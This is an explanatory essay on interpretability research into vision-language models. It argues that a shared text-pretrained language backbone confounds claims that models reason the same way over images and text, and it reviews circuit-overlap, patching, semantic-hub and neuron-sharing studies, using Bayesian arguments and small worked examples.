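# Shared language backbones as a confound in claims that reasoning is the same across images and text

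## How images enter a language model, and why that complicates claims of universality

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. People use these models to caption photographs, read scanned documents and answer questions about charts. Most contain a large language model that finished training on text before developers connected it to images. In this design, which *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) calls late fusion, a small projection layer joins the pretrained language model to a separately pretrained vision encoder. The language model is then the system's language backbone, and it processes both the text and the projected image features.

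Researchers who look inside these models sometimes find that an image and a sentence with the same content lead to similar internal states, or that the same components work on both. In a late-fusion model, both inputs run through the same weights, which came from training on text, and these shared weights could produce the similarity by themselves. The shared backbone is therefore a confound for the claim that there is one good way to solve the problem, and that learning from images and learning from text both lead to it.

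### One image through LLaVA

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) presented LLaVA (Large Language and Vision Assistant), the usual reference design. According to *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (Shapourian, Hejazi and colleagues, 2026), Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, InternVL3, GLM4.5 and Molmo all follow LLaVA's approach. The numbers below are for the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, the successor model.

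Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a man and asks what colour his shirt is. The software first resizes the photograph to 336 × 336 pixels and cuts it into squares of 14 × 14 pixels, called patches. This makes 24 rows of 24 patches, or 576 in total, which matches the number of visual tokens that *Visual Funnel* (2025) gives for this model.

The patches go into the vision encoder, which in LLaVA is CLIP, a network trained to match images with their captions. Vo (2026) explains in the textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* that this type of encoder turns each patch into a vector, and the vectors then exchange information through self-attention, so each one carries local detail and some context from the rest of the image. The output is a list of 576 vectors, v₁ to v₅₇₆. Each has 1,024 entries, while the backbone (here Vicuna, a text model) uses vectors of 4,096 entries, as *OnceSelect* (2026)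 reports in its training details.

So the vectors have the wrong size for the backbone, and there is no reason to expect their directions to mean anything to it either. The projector handles both problems. In the original LLaVA it is a single matrix:

h = Wv

The projection matrix turns each image vector v into a vector h of the same size as a word embedding, the vector a language model uses to represent a piece of text. LLaVA-1.5 replaces the matrix with a two-layer network, which *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) found to improve the model. Either projector is much smaller than the backbone. A matrix from 1,024 to 4,096 dimensions has about 4.2 million weights, while the backbone has roughly 7 billion.

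The model then places the 576 projected vectors in one sequence with the embeddings of the question and passes it through the backbone. In every layer, each attention head multiplies every vector by the same matrices, whether the vector came from a corner of the photograph or from the word "shirt", and the feed-forward layers do the same. At the end, the backbone assigns probabilities to possible next pieces of text, appends one, and repeats. As Shapourian and colleagues describe, training leaves the visual tokens out of the loss, so the model never has to predict an image, and training shapes the image vectors only by how well they help to predict words.

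Some models don't fully share parameters between images and text. Flamingo, an earlier model, lets text draw on image features through separate cross-attention layers. NaViL and Mono-InternVL send visual and text tokens through different feed-forward layers. ZAYA1-VL-8B adds small weight adjustments that only visual tokens activate. However, Shapourian and colleagues write that most vision-language models process both kinds of token with identical parameters, which they consider a weakness because training on one kind of input can degrade performance on the other.

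### What training changes

Developers usually train the system in stages that differ in which weights can change. The table compares the original LLaVA with Qwen3-VL, whose training the Qwen Team (2025) describes in *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*.

| Stage | Vision encoder | Projector | Language backbone | Data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA, alignment | frozen | trained | frozen | 595,000 image–caption pairs |
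| LLaVA, instruction tuning (chatbot) | frozen | trained | trained | 158,000 examples |
| Qwen3-VL, alignment | frozen | trained | frozen | about 67 billion tokens |
| Qwen3-VL, three further pretraining stages | trained | trained | trained | about 2.1 trillion tokens in total |

The alignment stage matters most for the confound. The error in predicting the caption is propagated back through the frozen backbone to the projector, the only part being trained. Training therefore adjusts the projector to produce vectors that make the unchanged text model output the right caption. Liu and colleagues describe this as "training a compatible visual tokenizer for the frozen LLM". Finding that a model reuses text machinery after this stage is unsurprising, because the procedure leaves no other way to reduce the error.

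Alignment alone also works remarkably well. The LLaVA-1.5 paper gives an example in which the model, after only this stage, correctly says the shirt is yellow. That is a single selected example, but the survey *Multimodal Foundation Models* (2023) also reports that training only the linear projection was enough for LLaVA's chat demonstration, though training took longer.

Later training stages can move the backbone away from its text-only starting point. How far it moves is an empirical question, but two trillion tokens could change it substantially, so descent from a text model does not prove that any particular mechanism survived. The starting point can still have lasting effects. *Let ViT Speak* (2026) compares an architecture trained on image captions starting from Qwen's text-trained weights with the same architecture trained from scratch. While generating text, the Qwen-initialised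 versions directed much of their attention to the text prompt and little to the image. The basic Qwen-initialised version averaged 53.6 in the paper's evaluation, against 56.0 for training from scratch. A modified attention mechanism raised the Qwen-initialised average to 54.8 and reduced the imbalance without removing it. The experiment concerned the pretraining of vision encoders, so it provides only indirect evidence about finished chat models.

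An architecture diagram does not show whether a model's decoder was first trained on text alone. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) study three models that all have an encoder and a language decoder. They note that Qwen2-VL's decoder began as a text-only model, whereas Gemma-3's pretraining included visual prompts from the start. The relevant difference is lineage, the chain of checkpoints from which the weights descend. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) still calls late fusion a prevailing method, but describes a growing shift toward models that learn from images from the beginning.

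### Circuits, patching and task vectors

Claims that a model uses "the same machinery" require a way to identify that machinery. The common unit is the circuit, the smallest set of a model's components found sufficient for most of its performance on a task. To find one, Nikankin and colleagues score every attention head and every neuron in the feed-forward layers by its estimated effect on the answer, and keep the top few per cent. They then run the model on a prompt while overwriting all the other components' activations with those from a prompt that has a different answer. If the model still favours the right answer nearly as strongly as before, the retained components are sufficient for most of its performance. Nikankin and colleagues take the smallest set that preserves more than 80% of the original performance.

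Overwriting activations in this way is a form of activation patching, which is unrelated to image patches. A researcher copies an activation from one run of a model into another and checks whether the output changes. If the answer changes in a predictable way, the copied activation carries information that the model uses. A correlation between two sets of activations would not show this.

A task vector is an activation that passes this test for a whole task. Luo, Darrell and Bar (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, give a model a few written pairs of a food and its colour, such as persimmon and orange. They extract the activation at a punctuation-like position near the end of the prompt, then insert it into a run where the prompt is only a picture of a different food. The model often names that food's colour.

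Universality, earlier called convergent learning, is a claim about many models. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Zoom In*, an essay on networks that classify images, that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." Their main example was the curve detector, a neuron that responds to curved edges of a certain orientation, which they found in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network. They called their evidence anecdotal, but these networks had different architectures and were trained separately, so shared weights could not explain why they all had curve detectors. A study of a single vision-language model does not have separately trained networks to compare.

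Even within one modality, later results are mixed. *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* compares pairs of large vision models and finds that each pair shares features, typically a few hundred, that reproduce 89–98% of the full circuits' classification accuracy in both models. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* looks at how language models compare numbers. Models in the Qwen family use a highly consistent circuit, but that consistency does not extend to other families, which produce the same behaviour with qualitatively different implementations.

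### Three claims that look like one

The claim that a model reasons about images and text in the same way can mean three things, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

Universality can mean that a single model uses the same parts for images and text, or within-model sharing. The task-vector experiment tests this, since the text examples and the picture go through one network. Nikankin and colleagues also tested it by comparing circuits inside one model, and found that only 18% of components overlapped on average.

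A claim of universality can also mean that a vision-language model resembles its parent, the text-only model it came from. Luo and colleagues gave the same written examples to two vision-language models and their parents. The resulting task vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.89 for the same task (1 means the vectors point the same way), against 0.58 for mismatched tasks. One would expect this if fine-tuning had left much of the parent intact.

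The strongest reading is convergence, in which separate training runs on images and on text, with no shared weights, arrive at the same mechanism. The best-known related claim is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis of Huh and colleagues. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) summarizes it as the claim that networks' representations across modalities grow more similar as the networks scale, which would suggest a shared statistical model of reality. Convergence of mechanisms is a stronger claim, because two networks can represent an input similarly but process it differently.

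Only convergence is universality across modalities. Within-model sharing and resemblance to the parent are both compatible with inheritance, which is similarity due to weights coming from the same earlier training run. The vocabulary makes these claims easy to confuse. Luo and colleagues ask whether different descriptions of a task "converge" to one representation within a single model. *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (2026) suggests that there are "universal inference units", based on a 74.5% neuron overlap between two Qwen2.5 models and some overlap between models with different backbones.

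### How much the evidence is worth

Bayes' rule makes the problem precise. Let C be the claim of convergence and O the observation that image and text processing overlap. Then

P(C | O) = P(O | C) P(C) / [P(O | C) P(C) + P(O | not C) P(not C)]

How much an observation O changes the probability of C depends on the ratio of P(O | C) to P(O | not C). If O is equally likely whether C is true or false, the ratio is 1 and the probability of C doesn't change, however striking O looks.

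Suppose the probability of C starts at 30%, and a shared backbone makes overlap 90% likely whether or not C is true. After observing overlap, the probability of C is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.63), so it stays at 30%. Now suppose the two models had no weights in common, and overlap would appear with probability 0.8 if C were true and 0.1 if it were false. Observing overlap would then raise the probability of C to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.07), or about 77%. These numbers are illustrative, as are those in the table, which adds two intermediate cases.

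| Case | P(O given C) | P(O given not C) | C after overlap | C after no overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared backbone | 0.90 | 0.90 | 30% | 30% |
| Shared backbone, slightly informative | 0.95 | 0.85 | 32% | 13% |
| Separate models | 0.80 | 0.10 | 77% | 9% |
| Separate models, similarity from other causes | 0.80 | 0.40 | 46% | 13% |

In the pure shared-backbone case, failing to find overlap is also uninformative about convergence, though low overlap between a model's image and text circuits may count against sharing within that model.

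The second row is probably closer to real models than the first, because convergence likely affects how easily a backbone takes in images. Overlap should therefore be some evidence of convergence, but a move from 30% to 32% makes it weak evidence.

The last row is included because separate weights do not rule out every alternative explanation. Transformers can resemble each other even before training. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), a study of language models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, found higher representational similarity among randomly initialised models than among trained ones, and attributed a substantial part of the similarity to shared architecture. The 0.1 above may therefore overstate convergence unless the study subtracts the overlap expected from chance and architecture. Common training data can also increase the overlap.

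### Inheritance and convergence can both hold

Biologists have long had to separate these two sources of likeness. Human and lizard eyes are homologous, because both lineages inherited a lens eye from a common ancestor, whereas human and squid eyes are analogous, because their complex lens eyes evolved separately. *Bringing Homologies Into Focus* (2008) adds that such statements mean little unless they specify which organisms and which aspect of the trait are being compared. For example, llamas and guinea pigs both have the protein zeta-crystallin in their lenses. They inherited the protein from a common ancestor, in which it probably catalysed chemical reactions, but its use as lens material appears to have evolved independently in each group.

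Inheriting a language model's weights explains why a vision-language model processes images and text with the same weights, but not why weights trained only on text can use an image after a single matrix multiplication. The matrix can rotate, stretch and combine the image encoder's output, but it cannot separate two images to which the encoder gave identical vectors. The encoder's output must already contain the useful distinctions, arranged so that a linear map can bring them into a form the language model can use.

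One explanation is that image and text representations converge. Vo describes images and text as different projections of one underlying state of the world, and if that is right, networks trained on either might recover some of the same structure. The other explanation is that CLIP learned from captions, so language had shaped the image vectors before they reached the backbone. LLaVA can't be used to tell these explanations apart, and neither can Qwen3-VL, because its encoder starts from SigLIP-2, which was also trained on images paired with text. An encoder that had never learned from text would be a better test. Even a clear success would show only what inputs a backbone can use, not whether training on images alone produces the same reasoning steps.

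## How much machinery images and text share inside one model

A shared backbone allows images and text to share mechanisms but does not guarantee it. For example, an attention head can contribute a lot to the answer when the input is text and almost nothing when it is an image. Researchers therefore have to measure how much the mechanisms for images and text overlap.

Experiments on whole layers suggest that one backbone can treat images and text quite differently. *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (2026) tested what happens when image features skip layers. Skipping the first six layers left average performance on six vision-language tasks above 90% of normal, and performance fell to chance only when the features skipped about half the network. Text inputs followed a very different trend. *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?* (2026) replaced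 vectors in later layers with less processed ones from earlier layers. With image tokens, the output kept much the same meaning however far apart the layers were, while with text tokens it got worse as the distance grew. Many layers seem to do less to an image vector than to a word vector, although they apply the same weights to both.

### Finding circuits for the same task in two formats

To find out which components do the work, Nikankin and colleagues built five tasks that each have a text version and an image version:

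- **Counting.** The model gets a list of seven objects, or a picture of objects, and has to say how many are of one type.
- **Arithmetic.** The model gets a calculation with two two-digit numbers, either as text or as black print on a white image.
- **Spatial ordering.** The model has to name the colour of, say, the third object from the left in a row of four.
- **Factual recall.** The model gets the name or a photograph of a person or landmark, and has to give a fact such as the athlete's sport.
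- **Sentiment.** The model has to say whether a scene is happy, sad or neutral.

The factual recall task excluded photographs that gave away the answer, such as one of a basketball player holding a basketball, because the model could have recognised the ball without recalling anything about the person.

They tested Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B, which has a different training history. The table gives accuracy and the size of the circuits they found. Each cell lists the text version first, then the image version.

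| Task | Qwen2-VL accuracy (%) | Pixtral accuracy (%) | Gemma-3 accuracy (%) | Qwen2-VL circuit (% of components) | Pixtral circuit (%) | Gemma-3 circuit (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counting | 79.3 / 70.9 | 49.3 / 66.1 | 89.3 / 73.4 | 5 / 8 | 7 / 20 | 5 / 20 |
| Arithmetic | 99.2 / 67.6 | 25.7 / 22.7 | 99.0 / 87.5 | 1 / 3 | 6 / 7 | 2 / 5 |
| Spatial ordering | 86.8 / 74.2 | 77.4 / 80.6 | 76.1 / 46.0 | 2 / 8 | 5 / 20 | 2 / 7 |
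| Factual recall | 73.5 / 68.1 | 83.4 / 45.0 | 80.7 / 66.5 | 2 / 8 | 5 / 20 | 5 / 20 |
| Sentiment | 97.4 / 92.6 | 98.3 / 69.7 | 98.7 / 92.6 | 2 / 10 | 20 / 20 | 10 / 20 |

The models did better on text in 13 of the 15 cases. Pixtral got only about a quarter of the arithmetic problems right in either format, so its arithmetic circuits come from a model that mostly fails at the task.

To score the components, Nikankin and colleagues paired each prompt with a counterfactual prompt that has a different answer. The quantity they track is the logit difference, which is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the counterfactual one. Activation patching of every component in turn would take far too long, so they used attribution patching, which estimates all the effects together:

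effect of component u ≈ | (a′ᵤ − aᵤ) × average gradient of the logit difference with respect to aᵤ |

Here aᵤ is the component's activation on the original prompt and a′ᵤ is its activation on the counterfactual one. The gradient measures how sensitive the logit difference is to that activation. It is averaged over five points on a straight line between the two prompts' input embeddings, because the gradient at a single point can be misleading.

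They scored components on three quarters of the prompts and tested the resulting circuits on the rest. The test gives a number called faithfulness:

F = (LD(circuit) − LD(nothing)) / (LD(full model) − LD(nothing))

LD(circuit) is the logit difference when only the circuit keeps its original activations, and LD(nothing) is the logit difference when every component's activations are overwritten. Suppose the logit difference is 6 for the full model, 4 for the circuit, and −4 with everything overwritten. Then F is 8/10, or 80%, which is the threshold a circuit had to pass.

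### Counting the shared components

Nikankin and colleagues define a component as a head or neuron at a particular position in the prompt, so the same head at two different words counts as two components. They split each circuit into three parts. The data part covers the list or image, the query part covers the question, and the generation part covers the last token, where the model produces its answer. The question's tokens line up across the text and image versions of a prompt, but no word in a list corresponds to a particular image patch. For the data part, they therefore ignored position and compared only which heads and neurons appeared.

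Their measure is intersection over union (IoU), the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Since large circuits overlap more by chance, they also drew random sets of components of the same sizes and corrected for the overlap between those:

normalised IoU = (IoU(text, image) − IoU(random)) / (1 − IoU(random))

A value of 0 means no more overlap than the random sets have, and 1 means identical circuits. They calculated IoU separately for heads and neurons and averaged the two, because neurons far outnumber heads and would dominate a combined score.

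The overlap was close to zero at data positions in every model and task. It averaged 12% at query positions and 38% at the generation position, where it varied between tasks. There are several reasons to be careful about treating the reported overall average of 18% as strong evidence that the backbone keeps images and text apart.

If two circuits are the same size, an IoU (intersection over union) of 38% means that each shares about 55% of its components with the other, and an IoU of 12% means that each shares about 21%.

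Unequal circuit sizes also limit how high the score can be. Gemma-3's text circuit for counting contains 5% of components and its image circuit 20%, so even if the text circuit lay entirely inside the image circuit, the IoU would be only 25%. Averaged over the 15 cases in the table, this ceiling is about 40%, so the average score of 18% looks less low than it would against a maximum of 100%. The 40% figure is rough, because images take up many more data positions than text does, and the query and generation parts may be closer in size than the whole circuits are.

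The random baseline could bias the result in the other direction. Nikankin and colleagues describe matching the number of components in the real circuits, but not drawing the random components from the same layers. If both circuits sit mostly in the same layers, the baseline underestimates chance overlap and the corrected figure is too high.

It also matters how much two circuits overlap when they ought to be the same. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples of a task in text-only models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. They then measured the share of each circuit made up of components that recur in at least half of the examples. The median share was 88.6% when the components were attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, but 3.9% when they were individual neurons. Two attribution methods applied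 to the same task gave circuits with an overlap of only 0.23 at the coarser level and 0.16 at the neuron level.

So an overlap of 12% could partly reflect noise in circuit discovery and the choice to count single neurons. Nikankin and colleagues averaged their scores over many prompts before choosing a circuit, which should make their circuits more stable than ones from single examples. One way to check is to find two circuits for the text version, each from a different half of the prompts. If these overlapped by 90%, the 12% would be striking, but if they overlapped by 25%, it would be weak evidence about images.

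### The same method applied to speech

Overlap is not always low when a second kind of input shares a language backbone. In *Who Wins the Conflict?*, Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to two models that take text and audio, Qwen2-Audio-7B and Ultravox. They gave the models written or synthetic-speech versions of sentences that differ in one fact, such as whether someone has been married two or three times.

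| Part of the circuit | Overlap of images and text (Nikankin and colleagues) | Overlap of speech and text (Cho and colleagues) | Effect of swapping the part, in both studies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data | near 0 | about 0.01 in Qwen2-Audio, above 0.40 in Ultravox | performance falls to about the random baseline |
| Query | 0.12 | 0.54–0.68 | small |
| Generation | 0.38 | 0.66–0.89 | small |

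The overlap at query and generation positions is much higher for speech. Speech may be easier to turn into something like text, since the recordings contain the same words as the written version. The speech circuits were also fairly large (20% of components in Qwen2-Audio and 10% in Ultravox), and the tasks were different, so the two columns of overlap are not strictly comparable. They still show that models with language backbones can vary widely in how many components they reuse.

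### Swapping parts between circuits

Two sets of components can do the same job without sharing any components. To test for this, Nikankin and colleagues swapped parts between the circuits. For example, they combined the data and generation parts of the text circuit with the query part of the image circuit, and ran this hybrid on the text version of the task. They then did the reverse on the image version and averaged the two faithfulness scores. They rescaled the average so that the bottom of the scale was the score from swapping in randomly chosen components and the top was the original circuit's score.

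Exchanging the query or generation parts did little harm, but exchanging the data parts lowered faithfulness to the random baseline. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the model processes the data differently for the two formats, then uses different components to do similar work on the question and the answer.

Ultravox has the opposite mismatch. More than 40% of its data components overlap between speech and text, but swapping the data components still ruins performance. The amount of structural overlap, whether high or low, therefore doesn't establish whether function is shared.

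The query tokens are text in both versions, which makes the successful swaps less surprising. The counting question is almost the same in each, except that the trees are "in the sequence" in one and "in the image" in the other. The same weights process it, and the model has to produce the same kind of answer. Components that detect "how many" would work in both versions even if the model represented images completely differently from text. Similarly, at the last token, the model has to turn some internal result into a number or a colour word in both versions.

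The comparison with random components does not remove this problem. Li and Subramani found that, for circuits made of attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, disabling another task's circuit lowered accuracy almost as much as disabling the task's own. Under one of their two attribution methods, the average difference was 0.7 percentage points. Many of the important heads and blocks therefore seem to be general-purpose, although neuron-level circuits were much more specific. A stricter baseline for the swap would take the replacement components from an unrelated text task. If those worked nearly as well, the swap would show mainly that the model has general machinery for reading questions.

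However, some of the success is not built in. Attention heads at later positions have to collect information from the image tokens, and swapping in image vectors should often fail if the heads that collect information from text cannot use them. The difficulty of this test depends on the path the information takes. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that models normally use a direct path to recognise objects but pass information through the text tokens to judge spatial relations. When the answer comes through the direct path, the query part may handle little visual information, so swapping it would test very little.

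Experiments in the same work replaced the image with uniform noise and patched in text-token activations from a run with the original image. These activations alone were enough for the task. The models could also still solve the tasks when either pathway was blocked. So a model may have several circuits that are each sufficient for a task, even with one kind of input, and finding different circuits for images and text does not prove that the model needs different ones.

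If the swap result holds up against stricter baselines, it will be good evidence of shared function within a model, though not of convergence.

### Moving late image vectors to earlier layers

Nikankin and colleagues also measured at which layers the data vectors of the two versions become similar. At each layer, they used cosine similarity to find the token in the matching text prompt that was closest to each image token. The average similarity rose slowly with depth. By the layers where the image vectors were most similar to text, the model had already passed information from them to later positions.

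This suggested an intervention called back-patching. The researchers run the model on an image prompt, record the image-token vectors in a later layer, and then run the prompt again with those vectors inserted in an earlier layer. In the counting task, for example, the best setting moved vectors from around layer 20 to around layer 15 in Qwen2-VL, and from layer 36 to layer 5 in Gemma-3.

Back-patching raised accuracy on the image tasks by 4.6 percentage points on average, which closed about 32% of the gap between images and text. The gains were uneven, with Pixtral gaining 17.8 points on sentiment and Qwen2-VL gaining 0.3 on factual recall. On 3,000 questions from VQAv2, a standard set of questions about images, accuracy rose from 65.0% to 68.2% for Qwen2-VL, from 62.2% to 66.2% for Pixtral and from 65.7% to 70.3% for Gemma-3.

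Back-patching sends the image vectors through some layers twice, so the extra computation might explain the gains. To test this, Nikankin and colleagues also back-patched the text prompts, and found smaller gains in roughly 79% of cases. The exception was factual recall in Qwen2-VL and Gemma-3, where the text control did better in more than half of the settings. Repeating the patch generally made accuracy worse. Selection may account for part of the improvement, because Nikankin and colleagues searched many pairs of layers and reported the best one.

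The result suggests that the backbone works better on image vectors once they resemble text vectors. Inheritance would explain this for Qwen2-VL, whose layers first learned to process text. But Gemma-3 had the largest gain on VQAv2, so starting from a text-only model is probably not the only cause.

### The semantic hub

Circuit studies compare the components that process images and text. Other studies compare the internal states those components produce, and seem to show more sharing. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a language model represents inputs with similar meanings close together in its middle layers, whether they are sentences in different languages, computer code, sounds or images. The name comes from a neuroscience theory that one brain region combines information from the separate senses.

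For images, they ran 1,000 photographs and their captions from the MSCOCO dataset through LLaVA-7B and Chameleon-7B. At each layer, they measured the cosine similarity between the hidden states of each photograph and its caption, then subtracted the average similarity for mismatched pairs. In both models, matching pairs were more similar than mismatched ones.

The subtraction is important because hidden states in a transformer can have high cosine similarity for reasons unrelated to meaning. But a positive difference shows only that the model's states carry some information about which caption belongs to which photograph, and this could be true even if most of each state were specific to images or to text.

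Their other test uses the logit lens. A language model turns its final hidden state into word probabilities by multiplying it by an output matrix O and applying the softmax function, which converts scores into probabilities. The logit lens does the same with the hidden state h of an earlier layer:

p(word) = softmax(Oh)

Wu and colleagues gave LLaVA images of pure red, green, blue and black. In some middle layers, the right colour word was the closest token in the vocabulary for more than 20% of patches. For ordinary photographs, they added up the probabilities of the caption's nouns at each patch. The totals were higher than for nouns from an unrelated caption, both in LLaVA and in Chameleon, which was trained on images and text from the start. They also compared patches with labels for the objects they show. Patches matched the right labels well in LLaVA, but in Chameleon the right label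 matched better than others in only one middle layer, and the difference was not statistically significant.

LLaVA's projector had to produce vectors that the text model could use, and an easy way to do that is to produce vectors close to those of relevant words. This can happen even though no training objective directly requires a patch of red pixels to produce the word "red".

The language experiments in the same work support this explanation. When models trained mainly on English process Chinese, their middle-layer representations are closer to English words than to Chinese ones. Baichuan-2, which was trained mainly on Chinese, represents English input closer to Chinese words. So the dominant training data shape the common space. By analogy, if image patches resemble English words inside LLaVA, the reason may be the text its backbone was trained on before it processed any images.

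Wu and colleagues also tested whether the common space affects the output in Chameleon. They showed it images with two colours and replaced the vectors for one colour's patches with the output embedding of a new colour word minus that of the old one. Then they asked which two colours were in the image. With the best choice of layer, the model named both the new colour and the untouched one in more than 80% of 48 cases. Because it still named the untouched colour, the inserted vector had not simply made it report the new colour everywhere. This is causal evidence that a word vector can stand in for a simple visual property. It doesn't show that the model reasons about images and text in the same steps, and colour naming is a very simple visual task. Even without the intervention, Chameleon could not answer harder questions about the colours, such as which country's flag has them.

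Wu and colleagues claim only that a single model processes several kinds of data in a common space, and they distinguish their work from comparisons of separately trained models. The task vectors of Luo and colleagues are also an example of sharing within one model.

### Separate streams that meet late

Similar states in the later layers do not show how the model reached them. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tried to trace that computation in Gemma-3-4B. For each feed-forward layer, they trained a transcoder, a network that imitates the layer's output using a small number of active features. These features are usually easier to interpret than neurons. They then calculated how much each feature contributes to later features and to the answer, and grouped related features by hand.

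Yang and colleagues report that visual and semantic features run in largely separate streams through much of the model. A picture of a sea otter, for example, activated a feature for sea lions, which look similar. Features that respond to both appearance and meaning emerge only around layer 20 of 34, and the streams merge in the final layers. In a patching experiment, they suppressed the visual features for Mars and activated those for Earth, and later features and the output changed to match.

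This fits the low overlap at data positions and the late rise in similarity that Nikankin and colleagues found, although the two studies define circuits differently. It also helps explain how Wu and colleagues could find a common space in a model that first processes the inputs separately.

The evidence on reasoning is less clear. When Yang and colleagues gave the model a picture of a simple sum such as 1 + 2, they found visual features for the result, 3, in intermediate layers. They suggest that the model computes partly in visual space. Their appendix also describes semantic features for mathematical operations in the middle and upper layers, which they suspect perform the addition. They acknowledge that features that carry out a calculation are hard to distinguish from features that represent its result. The study covers one model, the analysis depends on human labels, and the researchers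 ran the interventions on a version of the model with transcoders in place of the original layers. The study supports the claim that visual features persist deep into a language decoder more strongly than the claim that the decoder has a separate visual way of adding.

The streams can also influence each other before they merge. Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026), in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, placed the question before the image in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B so that the image tokens could attend to it. They trained simple classifiers to tell from an object's image tokens whether the question was about that object. In Qwen2.5-VL, accuracy was near chance in the early layers and peaked in the middle to late ones. It stayed at chance when the text described the objects without asking about them.

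Next, they averaged the difference between an object's vectors when the question was about it and when it wasn't. Adding this average to an irrelevant object's vectors could make the model treat the object as relevant, for instance by counting a blue cross among the green shapes. This worked about 60% of the time for counting and almost always for the other two tasks. Most of the added vectors also worked on tasks they did not come from. In later layers, the question strengthened the relevant object's colour and shape in its image vectors. Preventing further changes to those vectors reduced the model's confidence in the right answer, so late processing of image tokens has some effect, even if the general meaning of the output survives without it.

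The order of the prompt can therefore affect measurements of overlap. In Nikankin and colleagues' prompts, the image comes before the question, and an image token cannot draw on text that comes after it. If the question came first, the components that process the image could depend on the task, and their overlap with the text circuit might change. Song and colleagues extracted and tested their vectors only on image tokens. The same vector might also mark the relevant word in a written list, which would be more direct evidence of a shared mechanism than interchangeable parts at the question tokens.

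## Counting shared neurons between related models

Researchers can also compare a vision-language model with a separate text-only model, which at first looks closer to a test of convergence than comparing circuits inside one model. In *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a text model specialised in mathematics. They found 5,370 important neurons in one and 5,645 in the other. The two sets shared 4,703 locations, or 74.5% of the 6,312 that were important in at least one model. They say this reveals a "modality-invariant inference subspace".

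However, the two models are closely related. The language model in Qwen2.5-VL started from Qwen2.5's weights, according to *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), and Cui and colleagues list Qwen2.5-Math under the same backbone. The models could share neurons because later training left those neurons unchanged.

### Choosing the neurons

Cui and colleagues use "neuron" more broadly than the circuit studies do. They count the units of the feed-forward layers and also each entry, or channel, of the query, key and value vectors in the attention heads. Each token has one of each vector in every head. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives an attention score, which controls how much of the second token's value passes to the first.

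A neuron N counts as activated on an input x if setting its weights to zero changes the model's output by at least a threshold σ:

‖Model(x) − Model without N(x)‖ ≥ σ

To enter a model's set, a neuron has to pass this test on every probe input. Running the whole model again for each neuron would take too long, so in practice they measured the change in the output of the neuron's own layer. For channel c of a head with d channels, removing the key neuron takes one term out of the score between tokens i and j:

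change in score = qᵢ[c] × kⱼ[c] / √d

Most of the shared neurons were key channels, followed by value channels. The architecture may be part of the reason. Removing a query channel deletes the same kind of term as removing a key channel, but *Reviser* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B has 28 query heads and only 4 key heads. Each key head serves seven query heads, so removing one key channel disturbs all seven. Key channels could therefore pass the threshold more easily, whatever the model is reasoning about.

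The probe inputs also make it hard to draw conclusions about modality. The text model received word problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics questions, and the vision-language model received geometry problems from Geo3K, each with a diagram and the text of the question. In both cases the problem was followed by the model's own written solution, so a substantial part of both inputs was mathematical English. The test measures a neuron's effect over the whole input, so a neuron could qualify because of its effect on the words of the solution, even if it does nothing useful with the diagram. A much better test would give one model the same problem once as a picture and once as text, and measure the picture's tokens separately.

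Requiring neurons to pass on every input also favours those that matter for almost any text. Cui and colleagues did not remove neurons that are equally important for text such as a recipe. This is a concern because Li and Subramani found that many important attention heads and feed-forward blocks are general-purpose.

The researchers looked for mathematical content by amplifying shared neurons and counting the words the model then produced. They used GPT-4o to classify the most frequent words, and rated 80.4% of these neurons in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 96.3% in Qwen2.5-Math-7B as related to mathematics. But they counted the words in answers to mathematics problems, where numbers and terms such as "square" would be common anyway. To interpret the percentages, we would need the same counts without amplification, or with neurons outside the shared set amplified instead.

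### Why neuron numbers match only between relatives

The study treats two neurons as the same if they have the same index in the same layer and matrix. This makes sense only if matching indices identify corresponding neurons in both models, which they generally don't in separately trained networks.

A tiny network with two neurons shows why. Let ReLU(z) equal z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. In network A, neuron 1 computes ReLU(x) and has an output weight of 1, while neuron 2 computes ReLU(−x) and has an output weight of −1. The output is

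ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x

Networks A and B are identical except that their two neurons have swapped places. Both return 3 for an input of 3, and −3 for an input of −3. If we test them only on positive inputs, the important neuron is number 1 in A and number 2 in B. Matching important neurons by number would therefore give an overlap of 0%, even though the two networks do the same thing in the same way.

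This property is called permutation symmetry, and it holds for feed-forward layers of any size. Suppose a layer computes W₂ f(W₁x), where f acts on each neuron separately. For any permutation matrix P, which reorders the neurons,

(W₂Pᵀ) f(PW₁x) = W₂ f(W₁x)

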